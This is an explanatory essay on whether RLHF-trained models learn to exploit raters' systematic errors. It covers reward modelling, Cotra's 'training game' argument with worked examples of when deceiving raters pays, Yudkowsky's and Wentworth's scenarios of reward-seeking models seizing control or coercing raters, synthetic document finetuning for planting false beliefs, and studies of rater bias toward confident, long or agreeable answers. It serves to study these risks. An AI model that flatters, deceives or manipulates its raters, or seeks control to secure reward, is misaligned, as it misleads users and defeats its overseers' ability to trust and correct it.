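# Whether AI Models Trained on Human Feedback Learn to Exploit Their Raters' Systematic Errors

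## How feedback training works and what a systematic error is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. These people, called raters, compare the model's answers and say which they prefer, and training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and has been a standard part of building large language models since. Developers who use it don't have to write down what a good answer is. But raters make mistakes, and some of those mistakes are regular enough to predict. A model that could predict them might earn better ratings by writing answers that raters wrongly approve than by writing correct ones. Whether training pushes models that way depends on the details of a process with several steps.

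### From predicting text to collecting judgments

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it processes an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is a base model, which continues text without any particular tendency to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and a remark about the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

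This further training is called post-training. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate good answers to sample questions, then move on to feedback. They have the model answer the same question twice, and a rater marks which answer is better. Anthropic's raters for its early Claude models marked their preference on an eight-step scale with no option for a tie, but training used only which answer they preferred. Developers ask for comparisons because people can recognize a better answer even when they couldn't write it themselves. As Lambert notes, both answers in a pair may be wrong, and the rater's choice still goes into the training data.

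### The reward model

Training needs far more scores than people could supply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would say. It takes a question and an answer and returns one number. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, lists the factors compressed into that number: helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, along with the annotator's culture and even the layout of the screen.

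The usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let d be the score of answer A minus the score of answer B. Then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, d is 1 and the formula predicts that raters will choose A 73 per cent of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50 per cent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change it.

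Fitting the reward model works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. Each comparison adjusts the scores to make the rater's actual choice more probable. The size of the adjustment depends on the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given to that choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, so less probable choices move the scores more.

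The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Suppose 73 out of 100 raters choose a fluent answer with a wrong figure over a plain, correct one. The best-fitting reward model will score the wrong answer one point higher than the correct one. It is still performing its task correctly, because that task is to predict what raters choose.

### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for drift

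In the last step, the model being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy because it gives each possible output a probability. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the same sequence of collecting feedback, training the reward model and training the policy, and adds that in practice developers repeat it.

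Because the reward is only a stand-in for what developers want, they commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Here it is calculated from answers the policy writes. Each answer's probability under the policy is divided by its probability under the starting model, and the logarithms of these ratios are averaged. The result is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model.

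The weight on the penalty, β, matters a good deal. If the starting model writes the fluent wrong answer, which scores 2, half the time and the correct answer, which scores 1, the other half, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty writes the wrong answer 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and more than 99.99 per cent of the time when β is 0.1. A heavy penalty therefore limits the damage from a bad reward, but it limits the benefit of a good one equally, because it penalises movement away from the starting model whether or not the answers improve.

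According to Lambert's *Lecture 5*, developers who train on short mathematics problems now usually set β to zero, removing the penalty, because an automatic check of the answer is hard to fool. Developers are bringing the penalty back for stability in long training runs for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps.

### Three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "reward" and gives each a symbol. R* is true correctness, which is what developers want. Researchers estimate it with a gold label, the best verdict available, from thorough tests or from experts without time limits. R^human is an individual rater's verdict, usually given under time pressure. R^train is the inexpensive automatic score that stands in for the human verdict while the policy trains. In standard RLHF, it comes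 from the reward model.

A rater with ten minutes to check a program may try two or three small inputs, see that it works, and approve it, even though it fails on large ones. This error is a blind spot of the raters, and another rater in the same position would probably miss it too. The training signal can also differ from the human verdict, because the reward model is trained on a limited number of judgments and has to extrapolate. It might give a high score to a page of repeated phrases that any rater would reject. An error like this, which raters do not share and would notice, is a reward-model artefact.

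Wen and colleagues measured these relations for one programming task. They first observed that raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated this habit by setting the training signal to 1 if a program passed the two simplest of the task's tests. The gold label required a program to pass all the tests, 34 on average. The human verdict correlated at 0.59 with the training signal but at only 0.49 with true correctness, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Two human raters' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63.

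A crude two-test check predicted a rater's verdict nearly as well as another rater did, and better than the gold label did. The raters were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, and the researchers designed the check after studying how these students worked, which must have made its predictions more accurate. Verdicts on essays may be harder to imitate. The gold label is also an estimate, since a program can pass 34 tests and still contain a fault.

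### Random and systematic error

Random errors could have gone either way, so they average out over many judgments and can't be predicted from the output. A systematic error is a mistake that raters make regularly in a recognisable kind of case, which means a model can learn to predict it and collecting more judgments won't remove it.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how random and systematic errors affect the reward. If raters know which of two answers is better but press the wrong button one time in ten, the better answer still wins 90 comparisons in 100, and the reward model scores it 2.2 points higher. If instead 60 raters in 100 prefer the worse answer because it sounds more assured, the reward model scores the worse answer 0.4 points higher, and collecting ten times as many comparisons would only make that estimate more precise.

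The usual mathematical description of feedback attaches a random noise term to each judgment, which suits the button-pressing case well. But Casper and colleagues point out that real mistakes can be correlated across raters. The task itself can cause such correlation, since raters who must pick text that satisfies certain constraints may drift towards evasive answers with little content.

### Paid annotators and ordinary users

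Raters come from two different populations. One is paid annotators, who supply the comparison data for the most popular models, generally through specialist vendors. The developer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions for the annotators to follow. A contract may be worth about half a million dollars and run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and the developer discards much of the early data. Annotators judge many answers to questions they have no personal stake in. Casper and colleagues observe that vendors often pay them by the example, which gives them a reason to cut corners.

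Ordinary users rate answers while using a product. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers side by side and asked them to choose, and many products offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users get no instructions for rating. They have a stake in the answer because they asked the question, but the answer may therefore concern their own opinions or work. Lambert reports that John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, raised a related question about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also rate the reply, since flattery may sway them. Companies do not always train on these ratings, and some use them only to compare versions of a model.

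### Who does the grading in 2026

Human comparisons now supply only part of the reward. For problems with a checkable answer, developers replace the reward model with a program, a method they call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model asked to add the primes below 20 gets 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise, and a model asked to write a function gets 1 if the function passes its tests. This training produced the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lambert adds that those models still go through large amounts of RLHF.

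Checks of this kind run out where answers have no agreed form. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the trade-off: reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. Much recent work sits between the two and uses rubrics, written lists of criteria for a particular question. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the basic form, in which w is the weight of a criterion and s is the answer's score on it:

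reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

An AI model often assigns the scores. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 7*, the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. One criterion requires exactly five artefacts, which anyone can check by counting. Another requires engaging language that stimulates curiosity, so the reward again depends on a subjective judgment, this time the AI grader's.

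The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek describes a full system of this kind in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Tests and fixed rules grade the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with the policy itself, which grades using written rubrics and is trained by reinforcement learning to grade as well as to perform the tasks. DeepSeek reports that this needed minimal human annotation and gave robust scores. But because the grader and the policy are the same network, they presumably have the same gaps in knowledge, so it is harder to establish that the scores are robust against mistakes both would make.

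Human judgment can also enter a rubric indirectly. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write rubrics and rewarded it when a rubric ranked the annotators' preferred report above the one they rejected. If those annotators favoured, say, long reports for no good reason, training would have rewarded the model for writing rubrics that favour length.

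| Grader | Typical tasks | Where human judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Chat, advice, style | In every comparison that the model learns from |
| Test or answer check | Mathematics, code | In the choice of problems and the writing of tests |
| Rubric with an AI grader | Research reports, explanations | In the criteria, and in any comparisons behind them |
| AI model comparing answers | Chat, safety | In the written principles, and in the grader's own training |

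Cost has driven much of the change. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs one to ten dollars or more, and one from an AI model less than a cent. A rule of thumb in the field is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, whereas AI labels are consistent but biased. This is only a relative claim, and Lambert's own textbook warns of biases in human data, such as a liking for flattery and long answers. The leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive asset. Nobody outside them knows the exact mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models, so any claim about how strongly rater error shapes those models is uncertain. Rater error can clearly affect training much more when the model is giving advice than when it is adding up primes and a program checks the answer.

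### Synthetic document finetuning

To test whether a model acts on its beliefs about its grader, researchers need to change those beliefs. One technique is synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes many articles, papers and similar texts that support a chosen statement, and the model under study is then trained on them as if they were more pretraining data. The standard recipe in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens for one set of claims. The false claims used in that paper include bad advice on baking cakes and an invented result for a Kansas vote on abortion.

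The beliefs can take hold surprisingly well. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), notices at the top of the documents saying that their content was false weakened the planted belief only when the claim was egregious. The method is slow because each new fact needs its own training run. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a model once on many facts, after which it should accept any fact that appears in a marked part of its prompt. This comes close to the older method on some tests and falls short on others. With either method, researchers can make one copy of a model believe that its grader rewards agreement and another believe that its grader rewards candour, then compare what the two copies write.

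## The argument that predicting the rater pays better than being accurate

Researchers can use synthetic documents to give a model beliefs about its grader. A capable model might form accurate beliefs about the grader on its own, and might earn more reward by acting on them than by telling the truth. Ajeya Cotra (2022) argues this in detail in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*.

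Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, imagines a company called Magma that trains a single model, Alex, to do scientific research. The training covers a wide mix of tasks and follows the usual order of prediction, imitation and reinforcement learning. People supply much of the reward. When Alex answers a question, for instance, it gets a positive reward if raters believe the answer is truthful and a negative one if they believe it is false. Magma also makes ordinary efforts at safety by looking for bad behaviour, penalising it and testing again. Cotra doesn't expect any real company to do exactly this, but she chose a simple case to work out what would happen if nobody took special precautions.

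### From knowing the raters to misleading them

The argument starts from what Alex knows about its own training. Cotra calls this situational awareness and treats it as a matter of degree. A dog may grasp that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and a schoolchild understands much more about how a teacher marks. Cotra expects Alex's understanding to be at least that of a student of English who knows how the professor's politics affect the marks. Alex would have plenty of evidence, because every reward carries some information about what raters look for and what they miss. A model that can do AI research also has to understand how developers build reward signals.

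Alex's raters make systematic errors, and sometimes Alex knows better than they do. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, or that species arose by natural selection, it would probably get more reward for hiding or at least softening the discovery than for reporting it plainly. She would be very surprised if Magma's engineers didn't also mistake some truths for dangerous lies.

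Alex could also raise its ratings without telling outright falsehoods. It could seem kinder, more hard-working or closer to the rater's politics than it really is, much as a barista gets bigger tips by acting more charming. It could recommend quick fixes, which people find attractive even when the later harms outweigh the benefits, as with diet pills and subprime loans. Or it could make a supply chain more efficient from day to day while leaving it more exposed to a rare and very expensive shortage, and a rater who looks at the daily figures would approve.

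So in some cases deceit scores higher than honesty. Alex can tell the truth when that scores best and deceive when it doesn't, a strategy Cotra calls playing the training game. Consistent honesty can at best tie with this strategy, and only if training contains no case in which Alex could realise that dishonesty would score higher. Even then the reward wouldn't favour honesty, and Cotra suspects, without defending the claim, that training would still produce a model that plays the training game.

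Cotra uses "incentivized" narrowly, to mean that a strategy would earn more reward than the alternatives. Whether training finds the strategy that earns the most reward is a separate question. Cotra rejects several arguments that training would tend towards honesty, while other researchers deny that trained models pursue reward.

### A worked example

Suppose each question has one true answer and one false one, and raters believe the false one on 10 per cent of questions. The reward is 1 if the rater approves the model's answer and 0 otherwise. If the errors are fully predictable, because the same falsehoods fool raters every time, a model that always gives the true answer averages 0.9. A model that always gives the answer raters believe averages 1.0, though only 90 per cent of its answers are true, so training to maximise the reward favours the less accurate model.

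Suppose the same raters instead err at random, with a one-in-ten chance on every question of rejecting the true answer and approving the false one. Honesty still scores 0.9, but now no other strategy beats it. A false answer scores only 0.1 on average, and the model can't predict which questions the raters will get wrong.

Real errors mostly lie somewhere between. Let q be the chance that raters will get a particular question wrong, as well as the model can predict it. Then

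expected reward for the true answer = 1 − q

expected reward for the false answer = q

and the false answer pays better only where q is above one half. In every row of this table raters are wrong 10 per cent of the time overall, and an honest model scores 0.90.

| Where the raters' errors fall | Best-paid strategy | Its score | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random over all questions | Always tell the truth | 0.90 | 100% |
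| Always on the same tenth of questions | Give the answer raters believe | 1.00 | 90% |
| 80% of the time on one eighth of questions, never elsewhere | Lie on that eighth | 0.975 | 87.5% |
| 40% of the time on one fifth of questions, 2.5% elsewhere | Always tell the truth | 0.90 | 100% |

The last row shows that an error can be systematic without being worth exploiting. Raters in that row are sixteen times as likely to go wrong on one recognisable kind of question, but a model that lied on those questions would earn less reward, because raters still get them right more often than not.

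This protection applies only when the model has to choose between a true answer and a false one. Embellishing a true answer earns more reward if it raises the approval rate at all. For example, raters might approve a true answer 60 per cent of the time when the model words it plainly, and 70 per cent of the time when it expresses more confidence than the evidence supports. The softer kinds of manipulation in Cotra's list are therefore easier to reward than lying.

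Exploiting raters' errors also takes skill at predicting them. In the earlier example, raters always fall for falsehoods on the same ten questions in a hundred. If a model tries to guess those ten and lies on them, it scores 0.94 with seven correct guesses but only 0.88 with four, which is less than it would have scored by being honest. A model that predicts people badly may therefore do best by telling the truth, while a better predictor of the same raters can gain from deceiving them. This fits Cotra's view that the problem gets worse as models become more capable, whereas many other faults shrink.

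### More careful raters

One remedy is to hire better raters. Cotra considers a scheme in which Alex answers questions from people who believe the Earth is flat, while people who know it is round decide the reward. Magma could repeat this at higher levels, with sixth-graders judging what Alex tells third-graders and ninth-graders judging what it tells sixth-graders. After enough rounds, Alex might learn to be honest with everybody.

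She accepts that this would stop some kinds of deception. But the chain has to end with the best-informed people Magma can employ, and Alex could do well by answering every question as if those people were going to judge the answer. In the 1400s they would have been the most brilliant scholars the Church approved of, so Alex would still have had reason to keep quiet about the Earth orbiting the Sun.

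Cotra is similarly doubtful about using a wide mix of raters. It would help somewhat, since a model that can't predict whether a conservative or a liberal will judge its answer gains less by slanting it. But the model could still use clues to guess who the rater is, and flattery works on nearly everyone. Requiring Alex to justify its answers should work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can settle the matter with little effort. In economics or public policy, raters have to weigh less conclusive arguments, and they may be as wrong about what makes an argument good as they are about the facts.

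In the worked example, the honest score rises from 0.90 to 0.99 if raters are predictably wrong on 1 per cent of questions instead of 10 per cent. On that 1 per cent, the false answer still scores 1 and the true answer 0, so Cotra is right that better raters leave some incentive to deceive. She doesn't estimate how rare these questions would have to become before training stopped producing a general habit of looking for them, which a developer would want to know when deciding how much to spend on raters.

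Cotra doesn't think white lies and flattery during training would do much harm in themselves, since students, employees and advertisers often do the same. But she argues that once a model with these habits was deployed and people could no longer follow what it was doing, it would probably try to seize control, because control would secure its rewards, or any other goal it had developed, better than pleasing people could. She assumes that companies are racing to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to produce them, and that nobody takes more than basic precautions against a takeover.

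### Learning the errors perfectly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, had made a related point more abstractly a little earlier in 2022. It is item 20 of his "List of Lethalities", a catalogue of reasons to expect such AI to kill everyone. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a long exchange between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, discusses the item. Yudkowsky describes the mistakes of human raters as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and argues that a system that learns perfectly from their feedback must learn those errors too. He attributes this to the data rather than a defect in the learner. The theory that best predicts what raters will approve describes the raters, including their mistakes, so it correctly predicts higher scores for outputs that lead them into a mistake. He concludes that the raters would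 die if an AI perfectly learned and maximised those scores.

Unlike Cotra's point, Yudkowsky's doesn't depend on situational awareness. A reward model that scores a fluent wrong answer above a plain correct one has learned the raters' error in his sense, even if it represents nothing about people.

As Wentworth points out, the item also leaves open whether training on human ratings would produce an AI that optimises hard for them. It concerns only what happens if an AI does so. Someone could accept all of item 20 and still expect a model trained on labelled examples of happy and unhappy people to turn out well.

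### Whether small errors mean small losses

A reward model with the raters' biases will be wrong in some places, and people will lose something of value there. Tyre asked why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would lead to a lethal catastrophe.

The worked example supports him. In it, lying earns more reward only on questions that raters get wrong more often than not, and if raters are wrong 10 per cent of the time overall, fewer than one question in five can meet that condition. So as long as the questions stay the same, the highest-reward strategy loses less than 20 percentage points of accuracy. Experiments with noisy data also seem to support him. Networks can learn to read handwritten digits with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one. This suggests that biased ratings should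 reduce performance a little and do no greater harm.

The proviso, however, has the same role as the threshold of one half in the worked example. When experimenters biased the errors until one wrong label was as common as the right one, accuracy fell from nearly 90 per cent to about 50. Item 20 is about cases in which most raters would give the wrong answer, and tolerance of noise does not help there. Such losses may also be hard to repair, because developers often judge a new model by collecting more human ratings, which will probably reflect the same blind spots.

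Wentworth objects to the word "bias" because it suggests ratings that are nearly right. He thinks a reward model that was slightly wrong everywhere would be tolerable, and that the danger lies in regions where people's ratings are very far from what they want. He begins with mild, everyday cases. Waiting in line might take up 95 per cent of a day at a theme park but only about 30 per cent of the memory of it, so a visitor's rating that evening would be a poor record of how the day felt. People also underestimate how much a long commute will affect their happiness. Wentworth acknowledges that nobody dies from these errors, and the examples show only that people's ratings can differ from what they want under light pressure.

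His more serious answer is that training favours a model that pursues high ratings, based on its own concept of the rating process, rather than human happiness. Wherever the two differ during training, the reward depends on the ratings, so this holds even if the model has an accurate concept of happiness. After deployment, the same model can affect the world much more. It might arrange whatever a few cameras will see and neglect everything else, or lock the raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button for them.

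Tyre replied that training would severely punish anything of that sort. He also thought that a model would learn simple aversions, such as one to hurting people, before it had any detailed idea of how rating works. Wentworth responded by imagining a test in which the model can put simulated raters into the suits. If the model knows it is in a simulation, it refrains because the real raters would mark it down, and the reward for refraining strengthens that reasoning. Outside the simulation, the same reasoning would lead it to use the suits. But Wentworth assumes a model that already plans around the rating process, and whether feedback training produces such a model was part of what Tyre was asking.

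Tyre then saw a problem with his own hopes. The model has to generalise enough that a penalty for stabbing someone with a pine-handled knife also covers a birch-handled one, but not so much that it treats every penalty as more evidence of what raters punish. He was only partly persuaded. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, seemed to him more like a set of overlapping rules of thumb than a planner with a single goal, and it had made him warier of predictions about what advanced AI must be like.

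The two did agree that most of the problem would go away if raters knew everything, because ratings would then match the truth throughout training. But Wentworth added that even then, the training data couldn't determine whether the model's goal became happy people or ratings that indicate happy people, since both goals would have earned the same reward. Cotra also concludes that the two goals would earn the same reward, but by a different argument.

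Hard optimisation of a flawed score needn't end badly in every case, and there is some mathematics on when it does. A commenter on the exchange, citing theorems proved with Drake Thomas, writes the score as

U = V + X

where V is the true value of an outcome and X is the error in its score. Imagine picking the outcome with the highest U from a larger and larger pool. If V has heavier tails than X, meaning that extreme values of V are relatively more common, the winner will tend to owe its high score to real value, and the expected true value grows without limit. Value can also grow without limit in some cases where the error has the heavier tails, provided that neither tail is very heavy and that V and X are independent. Another commenter doubted that independence would hold in the cases that matter, and the first agreed that it was a very strong assumption. Blind spots give a concrete reason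 for the doubt. If an answer wins approval by leaving out an awkward fact, the omission lowers its value and raises its error together.

The objection is therefore sound for a model that keeps answering the kinds of questions it was trained on, because the raters' errors limit the damage it can do. For a catastrophe, the model would also have to reach or create situations where approval differs from value much more than it did in training, and keep pursuing approval there.

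### Yes men

Economists studied a similar incentive in firms long before anyone trained a language model on ratings. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Canice Prendergast showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on the supervisor's subjective judgment of their work. The incentive arises because the firm needs a way to get workers to make an effort, and it doesn't depend on bosses being vain or foolish.

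The economist Robin Hanson restates the basic model in a blog post, *Why Yes Men*. A boss needs to estimate some number X, such as the best value for a part of a design. A worker can produce an estimate S, which gets more accurate the harder the worker tries. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own, B. These two estimates are all anyone will ever know about X, so the boss can't reward the worker for being right. The best she can do is pay more the closer S comes to B.

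This works well if the worker has no idea what the boss thinks, because the boss's error then looks random to the worker and the best way to land near B is to aim at X. It works badly when the worker can find out about B directly. Suppose a careful worker arrives at 100 while the boss privately believes 120, and the worker's figure deserves four times the weight of hers. If the worker honestly reported 100, the boss could combine the two figures and settle on 104. A worker who has learned what she thinks reports 120 instead and collects full pay, and the boss becomes more confident of a number that is too high.

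The same distinction between random and predictable errors applies here, with the rater as the boss and the policy as the worker. It also suggests why the rater's opinion matters less when the model has no access to it. A user who mentions a belief while asking a question reveals B before the model answers.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether, accepting less effort in return for honest reports. Prendergast also concluded that the pressure to conform causes inefficiency even when workers don't mind risk, which rules out one of the usual explanations for why incentive pay works badly, and that this pressure tends to push decisions towards the top of the organisation.

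Hanson thinks the model leaves out something about real yes men. Under the model, a boss should hide her opinion as long as possible, but the bosses of yes men usually make their views quite clear. He suggests that these bosses want to display dominance, or that they have bosses of their own who will think less of a manager whose subordinates disagree with her. If he is right, some of the conformity in firms comes from supervisors who want agreement, and measuring the truth better wouldn't remove it.

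Other economists have questioned whether effort and honesty must conflict. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract can make a worker both try hard and report truthfully, with no loss to the firm. Cummins and Nyman (2013) found that competing for rank can turn employees into yes men, whose investment decisions agree too closely with preconceived notions, and that paying each employee under an individual contract eases the problem. Feedback training also ranks answers against each other, but the similarity is loose because the same model often writes both answers.

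Ewerhart and Schmitz's result is somewhat encouraging for developers because it implies that the problem is the payment rule, not subjective judgment itself. But rewarding a model in proportion to the rater's approval is very close to the rule that Prendergast's workers exploit. A better contract also relies on a worker who understands its terms and chooses the best-paid response to them, and researchers still disagree about how well that describes a neural network in training.

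## What human raters regularly get wrong

Whether a model can gain by exploiting its raters' mistakes depends on which mistakes they make and how regularly. Raters make some mistakes because they don't take the time to check, and others because they lack the knowledge or information to judge. Developers could reduce both kinds by paying for more time, hiring specialists or supplying better tools. But some preferences, perhaps including one for long answers, may persist even then, and developers would have to correct the data or the reward model instead.

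### Facts that raters don't check

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone makes factual mistakes harder to notice. The researchers had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound sometimes authoritative and sometimes cautious. Crowdworkers marked which of the 1,500 outputs contained factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 of them themselves to estimate the true error rate.

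| Tone the model was told to use | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative outputs, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The researchers knew what they were testing for and checked only about 60 outputs in each style, so the error rates are rough, but the gap between the two groups on authoritative outputs is still very large.

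These crowdworkers could look up the facts, and were instructed to use Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for checking a pair of outputs, and median pay was above £13 an hour, which suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. Many probably judged by tone. More time might not have fixed every error, though. When the researchers included answers to a different question, crowdworkers rated those as less factual too, even though whether a statement is true doesn't depend on the question. Their poor overall impression of an answer seems to have affected how they judged its facts.

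*Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. It proposed scoring accuracy separately from other qualities. This helped when language models did the rating but made no significant difference with crowdworkers, perhaps because giving accuracy its own score doesn't lead people to check facts.

Annotators say they care about accuracy. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset in which annotators explained their choices in writing, 49.4 per cent of the explanations contained words related to correctness and 31.2 per cent contained words related to length. But annotators can only reward answers that seem accurate to them, and they may judge accuracy by cues that are easy to fake.

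Raters tend to favour answers with citations, even when the citations are irrelevant. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses public votes on answers from models that search the web. Citations that supported the claim beside them raised an answer's chance of winning (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant citations raised it almost as much (0.27), although voters could have told the two apart by opening the cited pages.

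Researchers seem harder to impress. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar voting site for questions about scientific literature. Its initial raters were 102 researchers, who preferred citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of the site's comparisons and found that researchers favoured answers with more varied sources but fewer citations overall. Both effects were small, at 1.8 and 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference.

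### Bugs that take expertise to find

Raters can miss errors even when they spend time and effort looking for them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) drew reviewers from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and spent about fifty minutes on each example. They still caught far fewer of the bugs that other contractors had planted than did CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write criticisms of code.

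The researchers attribute this mainly to reviewers making too few comments, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as not knowing a particular Python library, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. Longer reviews might help with the first problem, but a reviewer who doesn't know the library needs a specialist or a tool. The planted bugs were harder for people to spot than the ones models usually produce, so the result overstates how much reviewers miss in ordinary work. But the programs were short, and a large project has many more places where a reviewer can overlook a bug.

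### Evidence that raters don't have

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) deliberately kept raters from checking facts. They collected 266 popular misconceptions, such as that bulls are angered by the colour red. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the mistake and one that argued for it. The misleading answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so it was unusually persuasive. Crowdworkers mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them had stated the misconception themselves, so flattery can't explain their errors.

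Those raters could have found the missing evidence with a web search, but sometimes the evidence doesn't exist yet. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) describes a study in which 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before the work began and again once there were results. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the expected effectiveness score of the model's ideas fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while that of the human ideas barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78.

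The study shows that expert reviewers had overrated the model's ideas relative to the human ones, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better, because the final difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. Reading for longer wouldn't have shown the reviewers the results. If a developer trained a model on such ratings, the model would earn reward for ideas that sound promising, whether or not they work.

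### Length, formatting and tone

The best-known preference of raters is for longer answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website run by LMSYS, visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) added style to the Bradley–Terry formula used to estimate the models' strength from these votes. The coefficient for the standardised difference in length was 0.249, so if two models are equally strong, an answer that is one unit longer on this scale wins 56 per cent of the time. Lists, headers and bold type had much smaller coefficients, between 0.019 and 0.031. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth.

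Users still preferred longer answers when they compared newer models. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which covers models up to GPT-5, an answer won 20 per cent of its comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67 per cent when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Nearly nine in ten of these users had a college degree. They also favoured answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time.

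These analyses can't separate a bias from a sensible preference, because none of them varied length or tone while holding the content fixed. Longer answers may be better on average. LMSYS gives the example of a model that reasons step by step, which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be right. Slow answers may also come from models that think for longer.

If raters preferred longer answers because they didn't know the subject, experts should have less of this preference, but the evidence is mixed. Zhao and colleagues measured a length coefficient of 0.141 among their researchers, against 0.25 to 0.33 on public sites. Hou and colleagues also accounted for content and citations and found no significant effect of length in the same data. But in a second set of 169 comparisons, by annotators with or studying for doctorates, each standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's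 chance of winning by 21.4 percentage points. Those comparisons were all between the same two models, so if one model wrote answers that were both longer and better, the effect of quality would be attributed to length.

Formatting is easier to control for. Zhao and colleagues ask the competing models for plain text and have another model standardize any remaining formatting differences before anyone votes.

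### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues also studied what raters reward, using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of that choice, though raters rewarded truthfulness too. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

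Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a mistake, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates cases by whether the user's claim was valid. An AI grader, which matched human labels about 92 per cent of the time, scored how far each answer agreed with the user. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

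| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
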